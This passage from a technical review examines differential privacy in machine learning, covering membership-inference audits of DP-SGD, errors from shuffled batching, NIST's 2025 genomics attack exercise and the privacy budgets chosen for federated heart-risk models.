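Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues at Google objected to this framing in *That which we call private* (2019). They pointed out that an accounting rule cannot change a model that already exists, only the ε that someone can prove for it. If an experimenter fixes ε first and then works out the noise, a tighter rule permits less noise, so the model learns more and leaks more. If the experimenter fixes the noise first, the leakage stays the same and only the reported ε changes. They repeated part of the experiment, logistic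 regression on Purchase-100, and arranged the results by noise. Accuracy here is training accuracy as a share of the non-private model's, and the attack column gives the share of members found when the attacker wrongly flags 5% of non-members.

| Noise multiplier | Relative accuracy | Members found | ε by simple addition | ε by RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136.67 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 4.07 | 0.05 |
| 13.76 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 51.2 | 0.5 |
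| 6.99 | 14% | 5.6% | 125 | 1 |
| 1.06 | 71% | 7.8% | 8,421 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 92% | 8.9% | 44,770 | 100 |

With a noise multiplier of 1.06, ε is 8,421 by one rule and 10 by the other, and the attacker finds 7.8% of members in either case. Advanced composition gives the largest ε, 37,722. In their revised text, Jayaraman and Evans also note that the variants alone leave the noise unchanged, and they give most weight to the gap between guaranteed and measured leakage. Picking a budget by precedent can therefore mislead, because an ε from an old paper may describe much heavier noise than the same ε does now.

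### From an attack to a lower bound

An attack score and an ε are on different scales, but the definition of DP connects them. Take S to be all the outputs that make an attacker answer "yes, this record was in the data". With the record present, the probability of S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). Without it, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

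ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The outputs that make the attacker answer "no" give a second bound, ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR), where TNR and FNR are the true and false negative rates. The auditor uses the larger of the two bounds. In privacy auditing, the attack gives a lower bound on the algorithm's true ε and the privacy proof gives an upper bound, so the true ε lies between them. Because the auditor estimates the rates from a limited number of trials, a careful audit, such as the one in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), replaces each rate with the end of its confidence interval that gives the smaller lower bound on ε.

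Suppose an auditor creates an unusual record, called a canary, and trains 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without. The attack flags 200 of the models trained with the canary and 10 of the others. These raw rates, 20% and 1%, give an estimated lower bound on ε of ln 20, about 3.0. At 95% confidence overall, the true positive rate could be as low as 17.6% and the false positive rate as high as 1.83%, which reduces the lower bound to ln 9.6, about 2.3. If the developer claimed ε = 10, the audit is consistent with the claim, though the bound is far below it. A claim of ε = 1 would almost certainly be false.

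The number of models also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Even if an attack makes no mistakes on those 2,000 models, the auditor can conclude only that ε ≥ 5.6, because zero false alarms in 1,000 trials cannot rule out a false positive rate of 0.37%. To show that ε ≥ 10 this way, the auditor would have to train more than 80,000 models without the canary.

The formula gives ln(7.8/5), or about 0.44, for the Google figures, while the proof gives 10. Erlingsson and colleagues got 0.04 using a weaker conversion based on the difference between the two rates. In 2019, then, the measured ε was a small fraction of the proved one, which could have been due to a loose proof or a poor attack.

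### How close audits now come to the proof

Better attacks closed much of the gap. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) replaced ordinary records with poisoned ones designed to have a detectable effect on the model. Their method, ClipBKD, places the poisoned record along the direction in which the training data varies least, so that few other records push the model the same way. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues let the attacker watch every training step and insert any gradient. According to Modi and colleagues, audits of that type now measure an ε within about 30% of the proved value. The proved bound is therefore close to tight for an attacker with that much access.

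Few real attackers see the intermediate models. A company that trains a model on its own servers usually releases only the final version, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes, and the tightest audits may rely on artificial datasets that ruin the model. So auditors turned to the hidden-state setting, where the attacker sees only the final model. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), let the attacker choose gradients in this setting. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) used the same setting but limited the attacker to planting one image in the training data. Modi and colleagues count both audits as nearly tight.

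Their own measurements are much lower. They trained 200 models with a canary image and 200 without at a proved ε of 10, showed the attacker only the final model, and tried three kinds of canary. They also tested a defence they call filtering, in which the trainer, after each pass through the data, discards the few records in each class with the largest gradients. The table gives the measured ε.

| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST | MNIST, filtered |
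|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Given a wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Without filtering, the proved ε is 3 to 21 times the measured ε. With filtering, the measured ε falls to nearly zero, and test accuracy drops by about a percentage point or less.

If anything, the figures for DP-SGD overstate the attacker's success, because Modi and colleagues took two common shortcuts. They chose the best decision threshold on the same models they used to measure the error rates, so some of the measured success may be luck. They also assumed that the trade-off between the two kinds of error has the exact shape that Gaussian noise produces, and extrapolated from a single point. That assumption can fail when training uses random batches or hides its intermediate steps. When they chose the threshold on separate models,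 the audits of DP-SGD often became 3 to 10 times looser, and a stricter correction for multiple tests often left a measured ε near zero. The earlier, nearly tight audits used the same shortcuts, so their 30% figure is less certain than it appears.

### Audits of federated training

In collaborative learning, the relevant audit depends on the attacker. Each participant in federated averaging sees the intermediate models, and a dishonest one can send back any update it likes. The hidden-state figures therefore apply to an outsider who queries the finished model. A rival bank in the same consortium is closer to the attacker with full access, for whom the proven privacy bound is nearly tight.

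Direct measurements are rarer. *KV-Auditor* (2025) lists CANIFE, by Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, as the first audit of federated learning with DP. In CANIFE, an honest server adds one specially built canary client and measures how much a single round leaks.

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) audits a whole training run without repeating it. The auditor adds many canary clients, each of which sends the same random update, scaled to the clip norm, in every round it joins. Random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the canaries barely interfere with one another and a single run yields hundreds of independent tests. After training, the auditor measures how closely the final model's total movement lines up with each canary's direction and compares the result with what chance alone would produce. On a single release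 of a noisy sum, where the correct answer is known exactly, the method's estimates with a million parameters were 0.99, 2.96 and 10.0 for proved budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

The number of canaries in those tests was the square root of the number of parameters, or 1,000 for a million-parameter model. Adding that many clients is feasible in a phone network but not in a consortium of five hospitals. Small consortia also face a more basic obstacle. In *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), noise that hid whole clients made training diverge with five institutions, as the arithmetic for small cohorts suggests. The comparison with DP therefore had to use centralised training on Texas-100, a standard benchmark for membership attacks. The non-private model leaked clearly there, with the attack ranking a member above a non-member 79%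 of the time.

Audits can also help when ε values can't be compared directly. A 2022 thesis, *Improved usability of differential privacy in machine learning*, used measured lower bounds to compare local DP with central DP, including in federated models. NIST's 2025 genomics test, covered in the next section, also measured leakage at different budgets.

### When the reported ε is wrong

A lower bound above the claimed ε is evidence that the claim is false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes this test for a pair of neighbouring datasets. The best-documented failure is in how training code picks its batches.

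The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record enters each batch independently with a small probability. This random sampling adds privacy protection, as random cohorts do in federated training. But Poisson batches vary in size, and drawing them requires random access to the whole dataset, which is slow. Most code instead shuffles the data once per pass and cuts it into equal batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass. Nobody has a tight proof for shuffling, and many developers report the ε that Poisson sampling would give.

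Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured how far off that is. They studied a simplified version of DP-SGD in which each step releases a noisy batch total. Every record contributes −1 except the target, which contributes +1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. With batches of size B, every total before noise is −B except that of the target's batch, which is −B + 2 if the target is present and −B + 1 if it is not. The attacker considers every batch in which the odd total could have occurred. They ran this audit 10 million times for each of 101 settings from two published papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In two-thirds of the settings, the measured ε was substantially above the reported one.

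| Dataset | Reported ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

In the worst case, a reported ε of 3 meant one record could change the odds of an output by at most a factor of 20, but the audit showed that the true factor was at least 338,000. The reported ε was almost right for the CIFAR-10 run, which had heavy noise and 11 batches per pass. The MNLI run had light noise and 781 batches per pass.

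Incomplete shuffling weakens privacy further. Some programs save memory by shuffling only within a small buffer. At a reported ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000. Other programs split the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, which raised the measured ε to 1.00. A search of public GitHub code found this second mistake in 290 files, or 2.6% of those that both batch and shuffle, although these programs were for non-private training.

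The size of the error depends on the attacker. On a fashion-image dataset with a reported ε of 1 and batches of 100, an attacker who could set every gradient measured an ε of 4.06. A second attacker, who could set the target's gradient and one other gradient per batch, measured about 3.5. A third, who controlled only the target's gradient, never measured an ε above the reported value. With batches of 1,000, the second attacker measured only 0.96, just under the reported value. The false claim may therefore do little harm if the attacker is ordinary, but the guarantee still fails, because DP is supposed to hold against every attacker.

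Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, reached the same conclusion by proving lower bounds for shuffling over several passes. They also built a way to run true Poisson sampling on large datasets using massively parallel computation, so speed is now a weaker reason to shuffle instead. Institutions that train together should check this point in particular, because a hospital that protects single patients with DP-SGD usually reports an ε that assumes randomly sampled batches, while a standard data loader shuffles.

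### A pessimistic guarantee or a weak attack?

A measured ε of 0.5 against a proved 10 has two possible explanations, and there is good evidence for each.

Past audits support the weak-attack explanation. DP-SGD is essentially the algorithm that Jayaraman and Evans attacked, yet its measured ε rose from a few hundredths or tenths to near the proved value as attackers got more access and better canaries. The shuffling audits show the same effect within a single experiment, where the weakest attacker found no violation in code that did violate its guarantee. Defences without a proof have fared badly for this reason. HAMP, for example, hides a model's confidence, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence scores. But when Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only the predicted labels for shifted and flipped copies of an image, it found 28.5% of the mislabelled records planted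 in HAMP's training data while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand.

Filtering has a privacy proof, because each record's score depends only on that record and the already noisy model, so two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after the trainer removes the top scorers from both. But the proven ε is still 10. The measured ε fell to near zero, which may mean that filtering protects people better than anyone can prove, or that current attacks miss what remains. Modi and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They did defeat the filter with two groups of artificial gradients, 500 in one and 600 in the other, that cancel out in normal training. If the filter removes only the first group, nothing cancels the second, and the measured ε for the group as a whole rose from 4.43 to 27.26, the most their method can return with 400 models. The attacker must know the filter's settings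 and control the gradients, and a similar attack with planted images failed.

The other explanation, that the guarantee is pessimistic, fits ordinary records well. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiment, logistic regression on CIFAR-100 leaked little even without noise. Of the records the attacker flagged, 56% were members, against 50% for guessing. That model had not memorised much, so there was little for DP to hide. Noise did make a difference for the neural network, even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful guarantee. At that budget, an attacker who kept only the records flagged in all five trained models found 2,386 of the 10,000 members, and 82% of those flags were correct. With one non-private model, the attacker found 7,716 members, and 94% of the flags were correct. Results like this underlie the argument that a large ε can still protect people, which a later section examines.

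How much a record leaks also depends on how unusual it is. Modi and colleagues trained unfiltered models on a version of MNIST in which three-quarters of the digits in each class have one colour and the rest another. A canary in the common colour gave a measured ε of 0.043, and one in the rare colour gave 1.145. The proved ε covers both, so it is very pessimistic for the common colour and less so for the rare one. In a hospital's data, a patient with a rare disease is like the rare-colour canary, and an audit that plants only typical records would miss that patient's risk.

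Filtering lowers that risk by removing such records from training. When the rare colour made up 25% of each class, the filter dropped 3% to 4% of the rare-coloured digits and about 1% of the others. When it made up 0.5%, the filter dropped all the rare-coloured digits, so the model learned nothing further from them.

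## The NIST genomics test of 2025: a budget that leaks and a budget that stops learning

Most of those audits attacked image classifiers trained on data held in one place. In 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, tested noise in a setting closer to a hospital consortium, where a few institutions each hold a small number of very detailed records. It trained models on genetic data at different privacy budgets and invited the public to attack them.

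### The exercise

NIST worked with the research organisations MITRE and Knexus and with xD, a technology team at the US Census Bureau. NIST's *PETs Testbeds* (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies) explains that they began with soybeans because plant data puts nobody's privacy at risk. The models used the 125,767 genetic features in each record to predict a trait, such as the oil content of the seeds. The smaller clients had about 50 records each and the larger ones about 200, according to the organisers' presentation of their results in NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026).

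*Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Mitchell, 2025) lists three settings for the four soybean clients: no DP, ε = 200 and ε = 10. For the private models, each client ran DP-SGD on its own data with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a clip norm of 2, so ε covers one record. Every model trained for 100 epochs. At ε = 200, one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 10⁸⁷, which is no meaningful guarantee. The organisers included this setting to find out whether noise too weak to hurt accuracy could still stop real attacks.

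NIST chose the lower budgets by requiring every client except the smallest to reach at least 70% accuracy on its own training data. This meant using an ε of at least 5 for the soybean task and at least 20 for a harder second task with dog genomes. The requirement is lenient because a model can meet it by memorising its training records and still fail on new ones.

NIST (2025) assumed that the coordinating server was untrusted and might be compromised. An attacker with access to the server sees each client's model separately, before the server averages them. NIST also gave participants the membership list of one client, Client 4, as if that client were colluding with the server.

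### What the attackers recovered

In the soybean membership task, attackers received 73 records and tried to identify which client had trained on each. Random assignment gets about 26% right. One participant ran seven standard membership tests on every record and trained another model to combine the results. The table compares this combined attack with the next-best entry, and then with a simpler test that uses only the model's loss. The last four rows cover only Client 4, which had 13 members among 116 records.

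| Measure | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records matched, combined attack | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Records matched, next-best entry | 30.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Members found at 1% false positives, combined attack | 6 of 13 (46%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 0 |
| Members found at 1% false positives, loss only | 12 of 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Members found at 3% false positives, combined attack | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0 |
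| Members found at 3% false positives, loss only | 13 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 0 |

At ε = 200 the combined attack matched 28 records, and the next-best attack matched 21. With only 73 records, a gap of that size could easily be luck (p > 0.05). The evidence of a leak is stronger, because guessing would match about 19 records, give or take four, and 28 is well outside that range.

Most other entries did no better than guessing. Mitchell reports that the majority of teams re-identified 20% to 30% of the records, even from the models trained with DP. Random guessing would re-identify 26%. NIST also counted each team's best of up to three attempts per leaderboard update, and the best of three random guesses would average about 30%.

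The tests on Client 4 matter more for privacy, because an attacker who is sure about a few people can do harm even with a poor average score. At ε = 200 and a 1% false positive rate, the loss-only test found no members, but the combined attack found four. An auditor who ran only the loss test would have judged the model safe. Noise disturbs all seven tests in the combined attack, but their errors partly differ, so combining them recovers some of the signal.

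The sample has only 13 members, so each one changes the true positive rate by 7.7 percentage points, and a 1% false positive rate means one mistake among 103 non-members. The raw rates at ε = 200 would give an auditor a lower bound on ε of about 3.5, but allowing for sampling error would reduce it to about 0.5. The zeros at ε = 10 are also weak evidence, because an attack that finds 20% of members on average would miss all 13 about once in 18 tries.

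At ε = 10, the mathematical guarantee still provides some protection. If every training step uses all of a client's records, the exact analysis of Gaussian noise shows that an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can find at most 37% of members. At ε = 200, there is effectively no limit on the share of members the attacker could find.

### What the models learned

The same participant measured accuracy in a separate simulation with four clients and 50 rounds of federated averaging. The simulation used 80% of the labelled records for training and the rest for testing. The task was to sort plants into four classes, so random guessing would be about 25% accurate. Clients trained for 1, 5 or 20 local epochs per round.

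Without DP, the model reached about 93% whatever the number of local epochs. At ε = 200, it reached 83% to 85% with 1 or 5 epochs and 79.8% with 20. The participant attributes that drop to clipping and thinks more local training makes the distortion from clipping worse. Noise may also contribute, because if the budget covers the whole run, training for 20 epochs requires roughly 4.5 times as much noise at every step as training for 1.

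At ε = 10 none of the three runs converged, and their final accuracy ranged from 16% to 47%. The low end fits the participant's description of the results as near or below the level of guessing, but 47% is almost twice the chance level, so the model learned something in at least one setting. That accuracy is still about half that of the model without DP, and too low to deploy.

The simulation probably makes every setting look better than it is, because it divided the records evenly among the clients, whereas the organisers deliberately made theirs unequal. NIST admits that the task models did not perform exceptionally even without noise. In later conversations, the organisers found nobody who had used federated learning on genomic data to learn something that changed clinical practice.

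The leakage and accuracy figures also come from different models. The attacks targeted models trained for 100 epochs, long enough to overfit badly, which makes members of the training set easier to spot. The accuracy figures come from models trained with 50 rounds of averaging. A model that reached 84% at ε = 200 may therefore leak less than the table suggests, but confirming this would require attacking the simulated models.

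### The organisers' less favourable verdict

NIST's own summary is less favourable to DP. The organisers found that the most successful membership attacks worked about equally well against models with ε = 10, with ε = 200 and without DP, although the models' accuracy differed greatly. The best attack on the most vulnerable client's model had an 80% success rate. The organisers write that as they lowered ε, "we lost utility before we gained privacy", and attacks still worked against models that could no longer classify anything.

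This is hard to reconcile with the chance-level scores at ε = 10. One possible explanation is that the organisers grouped the records by genetic similarity to make the clients realistically different, so a plant's genes alone give some indication of which client holds it. According to Mitchell, MITRE's team started from the idea that soybeans from the same region have similar genomes and trained classifiers on that basis. Such an attack relies little on the trained model, so noise added during training would hardly affect it.

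DP does not guarantee protection against that kind of inference, because a pattern shared by a whole group would exist without any particular record. If the most successful attacks relied on such patterns, the 80% would overstate how much the models leaked. The organisers could check by running the same attack without access to the models and seeing how far its score falls.

The exercise showed that a strong attack no longer requires much expertise. A participant called m00c0w gave NIST's problem statement and background material to OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o and used it to build what the organisers call a highly successful attack.

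Attempts to reconstruct genes, rather than detect membership, mostly failed, partly because the great majority of a genome's values match a public reference. An attacker can therefore score well by copying the reference and learn nothing about the individual. To account for this, NIST gave extra credit for recovering about 30 highly variable genes, which were enough to identify more than 80% of the individuals in the data. In the soybean data, attackers recovered fewer than 10% of these values at ε = 5, at ε = 200 and without DP.

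The models without noise were about as hard to attack, so noise did not cause the low scores. On the dog data, Anthropic's Claude and a MITRE team, working separately, accounted for how the data encoded each gene and reduced the number of dimensions. They recovered up to 40%, and the rate was the same at ε = 20, at ε = 200 and without DP. In another task, attackers had to tell whether a model update included a hound. They were right about half the time, no better than chance.

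### Too many genes, too few records

NIST's organisers attribute the difficulty to the shape of the data. DP works best on a table with many rows and few columns, but medical genetics produces the reverse. A hospital system may have 50 or 100 patients with a given condition and millions of columns for each.

That shape makes leakage worse. A model with far more adjustable weights than training records can fit each record individually instead of finding a pattern they share, and it then gives noticeably more confident answers on the records it has seen. Every genome is also distinctive. According to a review Mitchell cites, 75 statistically independent gene variants are enough to single out one person in the world's population.

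It also makes noise more damaging, as the earlier arithmetic for small cohorts would predict. Consider a plain linear classifier, simpler than the network NIST used, with one weight for each of the 125,767 features in each of four classes. That makes d about 503,000. Let m = 4 clients hold n = 100 records each and add their own noise at every step. Over a whole run, the noise is at least

√d/(n√m·√(2ρ))

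times as long as the signal. At ε = 10, ρ is about 1.55 and the ratio is 2.0. At ε = 200, ρ is about 124 and the ratio is 0.22. The noise is therefore at least twice as long as anything the clients could jointly learn at the lower budget, and as little as a quarter of it at the higher one. The simulated accuracies follow the same pattern.

More records per client would help most. To get the ratio of 0.22 at ε = 1, each client would need about 7,700 records instead of 100, which is not feasible for a rare disease.

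The organisers recommend shrinking the data instead. Their models used one-hot encoding, which replaces each gene variant with four yes-or-no columns, quadrupling the width of the table without adding information. If the clients could cut the 125,767 features to 500 that still predict the trait, the ratio at ε = 10 would fall from 2.0 to 0.13, lower than the full set's ratio at ε = 200.

The clients would have to choose the 500 features without looking at private records, or else count the choice against the privacy budget. NIST suggests starting with public knowledge about genes, such as reference genomes. The organisers had narrowed the data before training, partly at random and partly by analysing which columns mattered for the task. If that analysis used the clients' own records, the stated ε does not cover it.

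### The untested range between 10 and 200

The soybean membership task had only two private settings, ε = 10 and ε = 200, with noise about nine times as strong at ε = 10. The results support the participant's conclusion that tuning the number of local epochs cannot close the gap, but nobody tried an intermediate budget. At ε = 50, the ratio in the linear example is about 0.56, so a model might learn a good deal and leak less than it does at ε = 200, or it might do neither well. The dog data does not help answer this question, because the exercise's published accuracy requirement for ε = 20 concerns training records only.

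The proof guarantees little privacy for budgets in this range. At ε = 20, the exact limit for full-data Gaussian noise allows an attacker with a 1% false positive rate to find up to 87% of members, compared with 37% at ε = 10. Above ε = 20, the case for safety rests almost entirely on failed attacks, and at ε = 200 a better attack succeeded where the loss-only test failed. A consortium could reduce that uncertainty by testing several budgets between 10 and 200, attacking the same models whose accuracy it reports, and using far more than 13 members. NIST has since released the code and the soybean data, so others can now run those tests.

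## A heart-risk model at ε = 13.4 and the precedents cited for it

In *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction*, Tertulino and Alencar (2026) chose ε = 13.4, near the bottom of the range that NIST left untested, for a heart disease prediction model that five hospitals train together. They defend this budget with an argument about attackers and by comparison with Apple and the US census.

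### How the study works

Tertulino and Alencar simulated the hospitals. They generated 30,000 patient records with six features (age, two blood-pressure readings, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes) and used rules from clinical guidelines to label 17.1% of the patients high-risk. They then sorted the patients into five specialised sites, from a clinic for people under 50 with 13,130 patients down to a geriatric centre with 1,270.

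The model is a small neural network with about 2,600 parameters. In each of 100 rounds, every hospital makes five passes through its own data with DP-SGD, in batches of 32. The unit of privacy is therefore one patient record, and each hospital adds the noise before sending its update to the server. The server combines the updates with FedCVR, which keeps a running average of past updates (momentum) instead of applying each round's average directly, so the noise partly cancels.

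The main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged patients who are high-risk) and recall (the share of high-risk patients whom the model flags).

| Noise multiplier | Reported ε | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 80.5 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 6.6 | 0.65 |

At ε = 13.4, plain federated averaging reached only 0.72, and FedCVR without momentum reached 0.74.

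The noise-free F1 score of 0.84 is doubtful. Tertulino and Alencar report 79% precision and 78% recall for that run, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, cannot be higher than both. Those figures give an F1 of about 0.785, which would mean that the noise at ε = 13.4 lowered the score by almost nothing instead of six points. Tertulino and Alencar also write that the model still finds 65% of high-risk patients at ε = 6.6, but the 0.65 in their table is an F1 score, not a recall.

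They assert that a budget below 1 typically reduces a risk model to guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random high-risk patient above a random low-risk one.) But they tested nothing below 6.6. The noise-to-signal ratio used for the NIST data gives a rough guide. For this network and five hospitals of 6,000 patients each, the noise at ε = 1 is at least 0.02 times as long as the signal. The ratio for the soybean example was 0.22 at ε = 200, where the simulated model still reached about 80% or more. Real training can do far worse than this lower bound, as the drop to 0.65 at ε = 6.6 suggests. Still, this calculation doesn't show that a small model with 30,000 patients must fail at ε = 1, and larger batches with fewer passes through the data might do much better.

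### One budget for five hospitals of different sizes

Tertulino and Alencar describe the calculation behind 13.4 in two ways. In one passage they set the sampling rate to 1, which would mean that every step uses every record. A hundred such steps at a noise multiplier of 1 give an ε of about 98 by the zCDP formula. Elsewhere they describe random batches, and only that reading gives an ε close to 13.4. Approximating the whole run as a single Gaussian release gives an ε of about 11 for a hospital with 6,000 patients and 500 passes in batches of 32.

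No hospital in the study has 6,000 patients, though. That is the average. Every patient appears in about 500 batches wherever they are treated, but at a small hospital those 500 are a larger share of all the batches, so random sampling hides the patient less and ε is higher. The same approximation gives these rough figures for each site, with the same noise everywhere:

| Hospital | Patients | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Most members an attacker can find at 1% false positives |
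|---|---|---|---|
| Under-50s clinic | 13,130 | 7 | 19% |
| Diabetes and smoking clinic | 9,250 | 8 | 27% |
| Cardiology referral centre | 4,730 | 13 | 53% |
| Community hospital | 1,620 | 25 | 96% |
| Geriatric centre | 1,270 | 30 | 99% |

On Tertulino and Alencar's scale, a budget above 20 is weak and leaves a model open to membership inference. Two of their five hospitals, with 2,890 patients between them, have budgets above 20. The geriatric centre would need a noise multiplier of about 1.8 to match the ε of a 6,000-patient site. F1 fell to 0.65 when every site used a multiplier of only 1.5.

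### Does a weaker attacker justify a larger ε?

Tertulino and Alencar call the range from 10 to 15 "utility-prioritized". They argue that this range suffices because the realistic threat is a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct patients' records from the updates. They consider an attacker with unlimited computing power the wrong standard for a trusted consortium.

Reconstructing a record is harder than detecting one. By the definition of DP, an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record exactly is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the data, plus δ. At ε = 13.4, that factor is about 660,000. This is harmless for a medical scan, because the chance of guessing millions of pixel values is so small to begin with, but a record with six numbers is much easier to guess. An attacker who already knows a patient's age and smoking status may only want to know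 whether the patient has diabetes, and the bound at ε = 13.4 barely limits the chance of guessing that correctly.

The framework has no secure aggregation, so the assumed attacker, the server, sees each hospital's separate noisy update in all 100 rounds. The audits described earlier found that attackers who see more of the training come closer to the proven limit. Tertulino and Alencar ran no attacks, so they did not measure what the server could learn at ε = 13.4.

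If a curious server is the only worry, encryption deals with it without reducing accuracy. Zorz (2026), in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, describes a dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel in which hospitals encrypt their updates so that the server can combine them but not read them. Yüksel split about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals. Diagnostic accuracy stayed between about 97% and 99.9%, but computation rose by about 30% when each hospital held different patients and by up to 1,200% in more complicated arrangements.

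Encryption doesn't limit what someone can learn from the finished model, so the hospitals still need noise. The relevant attacker is anyone who gets the model, including the other hospitals, and we can't infer how capable these attackers are from the assumption that the server is honest.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports a related conclusion about synthetic health data. After three rounds of anonymous voting, a panel of thirteen privacy experts agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0. The panel recommends running the same disclosure tests on data with a DP guarantee as on data without one. This advice also suits a hospital consortium that relies on attackers being weak, because the consortium can measure what weak attackers achieve.

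### Other medical studies

The same team has since tested FedCVR on real patient data. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) uses 5,158 records from five public heart datasets, collected in Framingham, Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach. The unit of privacy is the whole hospital. Protecting a whole hospital normally reduces accuracy far more than protecting single patients, but the reported loss is tiny. The last column of the table shows the result of the zCDP formula for 100 rounds in which every hospital takes part, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

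| Noise multiplier | F1 | Reported ε | ε with full participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 79.5% | none | none |
| 0.8 | 79.2% | 4.2 | 138 |
| 1.1 | 78.9% | 2.2 | 85 |
| 1.5 | 78.1% | 1.2 | 54 |

The reported budgets are far too low for a consortium in which all the hospitals join every round. The accuracy is also hard to believe. Even at a noise multiplier of 0.8, the noise over the whole run is at least twice the size of the signal, and momentum cannot remove that much noise without also losing most of the signal. The results for single hospitals also contradict each other. In the Swiss data, 94% of patients have the disease and the model misses 22.6% of them, or 21% of all patients, so its accuracy can be at most 79%, but the reported figure is 90.2%. The figures for Cleveland and Long Beach conflict in the same way. The study is therefore poor evidence that a heart model can reach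 ε = 1.2 with a loss of 1.4 points of accuracy.

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports a more believable trade-off. It used DP-SGD to protect single patients at an ε between single digits and the low tens. For noise that hides whole hospitals, ε was between 100,000 and 1,000,000. AUC barely changed, but F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare positive cases, both fell. Training also took several times as long. Noise can leave a model's ranking of patients nearly intact while making its yes-or-no decisions worse, so a study that reports only AUC can miss most of the damage.

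Medical images are harder to train on with differential privacy. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), standard local noise markedly reduced diagnostic performance at strict budgets and often made training unstable. A method that varies the noise over time and between parameters worked better.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Overall accuracy hides these losses when few patients are at risk. In the synthetic heart data, a model that called everyone low-risk would be right 82.9% of the time. Plain federated averaging at ε = 13.4 scored 85%, only two points better, and missed 35% of the high-risk patients, compared with 22% for FedCVR. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that even a small drop may matter when a model supports clinical decisions.

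DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in every direction, but a group of patients contributes to the signal roughly in proportion to its size. A pattern found in 1% of records contributes about a hundredth as much as one found in all of them. Clipping can make this worse, because unusual patients often have long gradients, which clipping shortens. Tertulino and colleagues note the same problem for high-risk patients and cite Yan and colleagues' finding that adding DP naively can amplify the demographic biases in an institution's data. Neither heart study reports accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity, so readers cannot tell how much more accuracy a particular group lost.

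Small hospitals are in a similar position. Tertulino and colleagues report that joining the shared model raised F1 by 3.2 points at Cleveland, which has 303 records, and by 2.8 points in Hungary, which has 294. Framingham, with 4,238 records, had no significant gain. These figures come from the same site results as the contradictions above, but one would expect this pattern, since a small hospital has little data of its own. It also has the most to lose from noise, because if each site must meet the same ε for its own patients, the smallest needs the most noise.

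### Apple's daily allowance

Studies agree so little that people look to precedent. *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (Ghazarian, Zheng and Rakovski, 2024), a review of DP for heart recordings, notes that practical use requires several parameters for which no clear guidelines exist. Tertulino and Alencar cite Apple and the 2020 census as precedents, but their source for both is a 2014 textbook that predates both deployments.

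Apple collects statistics such as which emoji people use, and each device adds noise to its own report before sending it. In 2017, Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the software on Apple's computers and found that the privacy loss was only 1 or 2 for each item sent, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day. By simple addition, using the full allowance every day for a month could bring the loss to 480.

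Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, also criticized an Apple figure of 14 a day, which *Escalation of Commitment* (Muralidhar and Ruggles, 2024) quotes him as calling "relatively pointless". A budget of 13.4 for a whole training run is much stricter than 14 for every day of use, so the heart model looks cautious beside Apple's figure, but McSherry considered Apple's guarantee nearly worthless.

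### How the census budget grew

By law, the US Census Bureau must keep individual answers confidential, but it publishes counts for areas as small as a city block. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges some details between records. Its researchers then concluded that an outsider could reconstruct many individual records from the published 2010 tables, and in 2017 the bureau announced that the 2020 census would use DP.

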